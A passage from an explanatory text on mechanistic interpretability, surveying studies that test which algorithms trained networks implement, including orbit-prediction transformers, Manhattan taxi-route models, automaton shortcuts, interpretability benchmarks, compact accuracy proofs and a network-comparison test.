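Morrison trained two small networks with the same layout but different starting weights on 2x+2. He then retrained each on six new functions. Network A learned 4x+4, 8x+8 and 12x+12 faster than 4x+2, 8x+2 and 12x+2, and network B did the opposite. He concludes that A does not implement 2x+2 but might implement 2(x+1), and that B does not implement 2(x+1) but might implement 2x+2.

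B may have learned some functions faster simply because it started closer to them. For these four inputs, the average squared difference from its starting function, 2x+2, is 30 for 4x+2 and 54 for 4x+4. A's result is more informative because A learned the more distant functions faster.

A more serious objection is that learning speed depends on the learning rule. Morrison accepts that his definition makes a network's algorithm depend on its learning rule and training data, and he argues that this is less objectionable than it seems. But a network that computes w(vx + c), where v and c are 1 and w is 2, adds one to every input and then doubles the result. If the learning rule can change only w, the network can learn 4x+4 but never 4x+2. If an engineer instead fixes w and lets the rule change v and c, much as engineers often freeze some layers when they retrain a network, then 4x+2 needs one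 change (v becomes 2) and 4x+4 needs two (v and c both become 2). By Morrison's definition the network might now implement 2x+2 (double, then add two), even though its weights and activations before retraining are the same in both cases.

If "implements" refers to the steps a network carries out, this verdict is wrong. Learning speed can still be evidence about those steps, but researchers have to work out what speeds to expect if the network implements each algorithm under the learning rule they use.

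### Force laws in a network trained on orbits

Retraining can also test for an algorithm more complicated than a line of arithmetic. There are at least two ways to predict where a planet will go next. One is to use Kepler's geometry to continue along the ellipse the planet has been following. Another is to use Newton's mechanics to calculate the force on the planet from its mass, the sun's mass and the distance between them.

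Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then retrained it to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

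They also retrained it on 10,000 solar systems and used *symbolic regression*, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the force law its predictions followed. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which contains neither the distance nor the second mass. The search could find the right law, because it did so for a model given the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The transformer had learned to predict orbits very accurately without learning one force law that it could apply to a new task.

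The same study used a more general test, called an *inductive bias probe*. Researchers retrain a network on many small, made-up tasks in which the right output depends only on the state of the world, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. They then check whether the network treats two inputs alike when they lead to the same state. A transformer trained on the game Othello, whose top predicted move was legal about 90% of the time, scored 0.703 on this measure, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.708 for the same network without any training on the game. Vafa and colleagues found that the trained networks tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same next moves, which is all that predicting a legal move requires.

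Failure to transfer is weaker evidence than success, because retraining may not use a variable that the network has. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the orbit result to the way the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting activations, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and the best linear probe for a coordinate had an R² (the share of variation a prediction accounts for) of 0.86. A network that represents positions poorly can't accurately compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

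Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable. They then varied how many past positions a network could use and trained linear probes for the force and for the ellipse's size and shape.

| Positions the network can use | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
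| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

This pattern makes sense. With only two positions a short time Δt apart, a network can predict the next one from

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration comes from the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse, which also gave more accurate predictions because noise in single positions matters less.

However, this evidence comes from probes, which scored about 0.9 on both networks even for the quantity the network supposedly did not use. The force in these simulations depends only on the planet's position, so a probe may find the force whenever the network stores the position in a convenient form. Researchers could test the network with 100 positions more directly by giving the simulated planet a sudden push halfway through. If the network fits one ellipse to all the positions, its next prediction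 should contain an error that Newton's method would avoid, because that method needs only the last two positions.

### Taxi routes and the map behind them

A network can make legal moves while tracking almost nothing about the state of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. To detect that the program ignores the board, one has to look at long sequences of moves, or at positions where a column is full.

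They applied this idea to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". One network was trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks. All three chose a legal next turn almost every time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of starting points and destinations.

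A network that tracks its position on a map should allow the same continuations after any two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Vafa and colleagues scored the networks on this, with 1 being perfect. They also replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal turns, as if a road had been closed.

| Training routes | Score for the same continuations | Valid routes with no detours | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
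|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

They then tried to draw the map implied by the routes. Even the map from the network trained on random walks contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Occasional errors alone don't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that their transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

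For the network trained on random walks, that conclusion now looks doubtful. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could identify the current intersection from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also replaced the activations for the taxi's current position with those for a different intersection next to the destination. In 200 cases, the network's next move was correct for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the change and 8% when they used the activations for a random intersection. The network therefore has an accurate map and uses it to choose its moves.

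The network's mistakes come mainly from losing track of its position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. After a long drive, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can override it. The network may then make a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the real one.

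Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the continuation test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations at the end of both routes encoded the correct shared intersection. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of routes without illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the continuation score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Because the continuation score improved only partially, a weak position signal may not account for all the failures.

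The original conclusion holds up better for the two networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could identify with 90% accuracy only 13% of intersections in one and 17% in the other.

Unusual inputs can reveal a fault without showing which part of a procedure caused it, just as an error in a sum doesn't show whether someone added wrongly or misread a digit. Knowing that a network has an accurate map also doesn't show how it chooses a route. A navigation program typically searches a map for the shortest path. The network trained on random walks instead has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a set of activations that represents the direction of the destination and favours turns towards it. Without the compass, the network still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

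### Too few layers for the step-by-step procedure

Some algorithms need more sequential steps than a network has layers. Consider a light that is on or off, and a list of 100 instructions, each either "flip the switch" or "leave it". The obvious procedure updates the light's state after each instruction, which takes 100 updates, each depending on the one before. A 16-layer transformer that performs one update per layer can't run this procedure.

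The light is a simple *automaton*, a system with a finite number of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the next input. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can reproduce any automaton with far fewer layers than inputs. Their main construction combines instructions instead of tracking states. Two flips amount to "leave it", and a flip followed by "leave it" amounts to a flip. One layer combines neighbouring instructions in pairs, the next combines the results in pairs, and so on. The number of layers therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of instructions, so eight instructions take three layers and 100 take seven.

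Many automata have even shorter solutions, which need no extra layers for longer inputs. For the light, one attention layer can count the flip instructions, and the units after it can check whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues call all such solutions *shortcuts*. They also proved that some automata, such as one that tracks every rearrangement of five objects, have no shortcut with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width unless two classes of problems are the same, which computer scientists believe they are not.

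These proofs show only what a transformer can do, so Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with one to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 attempts was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. A 16-layer network that gets 100 updates right cannot be doing one update per layer.

This argument excludes less than it may seem to, because 16 layers would be enough for 100 instructions if each layer handled seven at once. There are only 2⁷ = 128 possible lists of seven instructions for the light, so a layer could store them all in a table. This becomes impossible only with far fewer layers. A single layer, for example, would need a table for 2¹⁰⁰ lists.

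The argument also applies only to a single pass through the network. If a language model writes down each state before working out the next, it runs through all its layers again for every state, so it can follow the step-by-step procedure. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to do this, and the models remained perfectly accurate on sequences longer than those in training.

Once researchers have ruled out the step-by-step procedure, errors can help them choose among the shortcuts, just as errors helped distinguish the computational governor from Watt's. In the training sequences for the light, each instruction had a 50% chance of being a flip, so the number of flips in 100 instructions was nearly always between 35 and 65. The networks were less accurate on sequences with a number of flips they had rarely seen. This is expected if a network counts the flips and has learned which totals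 are odd, but not if it updates the light after each instruction. A recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time, made no errors on the same sequences.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, predicted what several procedures would look like inside a network that tracks three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. If the network performs one rearrangement per layer, a probe on the fifth layer should be able to read the arrangement after each of the first five steps but no later ones. If it combines rearrangements in pairs, the probe should be able to read the first 32. They made similar predictions about the effects of replacing activations at different layers and positions.

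They found no sign of the step-by-step procedure, or of one that combines all the rearrangements at once. Every network they analysed in detail fitted one of two descriptions. Some combined rearrangements in pairs. Others first worked out the *parity* of the result (whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to produce), then found the rest of the answer by a similar pairing process. Networks of the second type could still get the parity right on sequences that were too long for them to solve fully. In some cases, two networks learned different procedures even though only the order of their training examples differed.

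The evidence is not circular, because the predictions came before the results and could have failed. But Li and colleagues stress that these patterns don't prove the network uses the procedure, even though any network that uses it must show them. A procedure they did not consider could produce the same patterns.

### Testing the methods on known machines

Researchers who name the algorithm in a trained network usually have no known correct answer to check against. They can still find out how reliable their method is by testing it on a machine they already understand.

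Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested methods from brain research on a simulated microprocessor in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). Their simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, had 3,510 transistors and ran three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*. In one test they disabled single transistors, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the three games. Such a transistor contributes to some simple operation, such as adding two digits, that the game happens to depend on, so calling it a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" would be misleading. The other methods also revealed patterns in the chip's activity, but not how it processes information.

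The chip is a warning about particular methods, though it differs from a neural network in many ways. Lindner and colleagues (2023) built something closer to the networks in question with *Tracr*, a program that translates an algorithm into transformer weights. Whoever runs it knows which steps the transformer carries out and where. But the weights are unusually tidy, with many zeros, so a method that works on them may fail on trained weights.

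Gupta and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test more realistic in *InterpBench*. They used gradient descent to train transformers to match a chosen algorithm under interchange interventions and to prevent the parts outside the algorithm from affecting the output. The weights look more like those of ordinary networks, but the researchers still know which parts should matter. They used these transformers to compare programs that search for the important parts of a network.

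Benchmarks of this kind can supply both probabilities in a likelihood ratio. Suppose a method gives a positive result for 90 of 100 networks that use a particular algorithm and for 30 of 100 networks that use a different algorithm for the same task. A positive result then multiplies the odds that a network uses the first algorithm by 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3. Calculating this ratio requires testing the method on both kinds of network, not only on those that use the first algorithm.

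The benchmark figures apply to a trained network only if the method works about as well there. It might not, because training could produce procedures that nobody thought to build into the benchmark, or store familiar variables in unfamiliar ways. Failure on a benchmark is easier to interpret, since a method that can't recover an algorithm from a tidy benchmark network is unlikely to recover one from a messier trained network.

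### Explanations that prove a network's accuracy

Another way to judge an explanation is to use it in a mathematical proof. Suppose a network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. Running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs would prove exactly how accurate it is, without requiring any understanding of the network. But this quickly becomes impractical, because each additional number multiplies the work by 64.

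An explanation can shorten a proof of the network's accuracy. For example, the network might attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. If so, one can compare numbers two at a time to check how much more strongly the network attends to the larger one, which takes thousands of checks instead of millions. Separate checks show whether it copies each number correctly. Together, the checks may guarantee that the network is right on at least a certain share of inputs.

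*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this approach on small transformers that find the largest number in a list. It compared 102 ways of constructing a proof, using networks trained from 151 random starts. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and explanations that matched the network more closely led to higher guaranteed accuracy.

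A proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explained part of a network puts the right answer's score 5 points ahead of its nearest rival, and the explanation leaves out another part that could reduce this lead by at most 2. The right answer is still at least 3 points ahead, so the proof can guarantee that the network chooses it. If the explanation leaves out three such parts, they could together reduce the lead by 6, and the proof can no longer guarantee that answer.

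A proof about a network's accuracy should be judged by both its length and how close the accuracy it guarantees is to the actual accuracy. Running every input gives the exact accuracy but explains nothing, while the shortest proof guarantees only that accuracy is at least 0%. A short proof of high accuracy is hard to find without identifying a real regularity in the weights, which is why Wu and colleagues' proofs counted in favour of their account over the coset account.

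An explanation can still be correct when the guarantee derived from it is weak. Trained networks contain many small, irregular effects that mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof that bounds each one separately has to allow for the case where they all add up. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of errors as a major obstacle, and it is likely to be worse in larger networks.

Proving a strong guarantee about a network's behaviour doesn't show that the network follows the steps of the proof. Similarly, a planimeter, which measures a shape's area as its outline is traced, doesn't follow the steps of the proofs of its formula. A proof about a network comes closer to describing the network's steps if each part of the proof concerns a particular layer and its output.

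### Comparing two networks without naming an algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, proposes a way to compare two networks. Sun and Toneva first make variants of each network by changing only parts that do not affect how it does the task. They then measure how similar networks are by how well a linear function can translate the activations of one into those of another. If two networks share an algorithm, each should be about as similar to the other as to a variant of itself.

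In each round, the test makes this comparison once from the side of each network and counts how often a network is closer to its own variant. The score is

1 − |count ÷ rounds − 1|

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. If the networks are closer to their own variants in ten of them, the score is 1, because the test doesn't distinguish the two networks. If they are closer in 19, the score is 0.1.

Sun and Toneva checked the test on transformers built to run known algorithms. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four procedures sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each procedure into a transformer and made 100 variants of each transformer with different layouts and weights. Pairs of transformers that ran the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures scored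 0.43 on average, and pairs with one sorting and one counting procedure scored 0.01. The test therefore separated procedures that compute the same function, and it scored more closely related procedures higher.

They also applied it to two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of completing sentences such as the one about Ana, Ben and the coin. Earlier studies had found that models within each family use the same parts for this task, but that the two families differ. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why.

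Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. A comparison of how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech gave a score of 0.48. That is higher than the average score for two different ways of sorting the same list, even though predicting words and identifying parts of speech are different tasks. The test also requires researchers to identify correctly which parts of a network don't matter, since otherwise the variants may work differently from the original.

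A high score doesn't show which algorithm two networks share. Researchers could try to identify it by comparing a trained network with one built to follow a named algorithm, such as the Clock. A high score would support the name if networks built to follow the Pizza scored low in the same comparison. A low score would be harder to interpret, because a linear function may miss a match.
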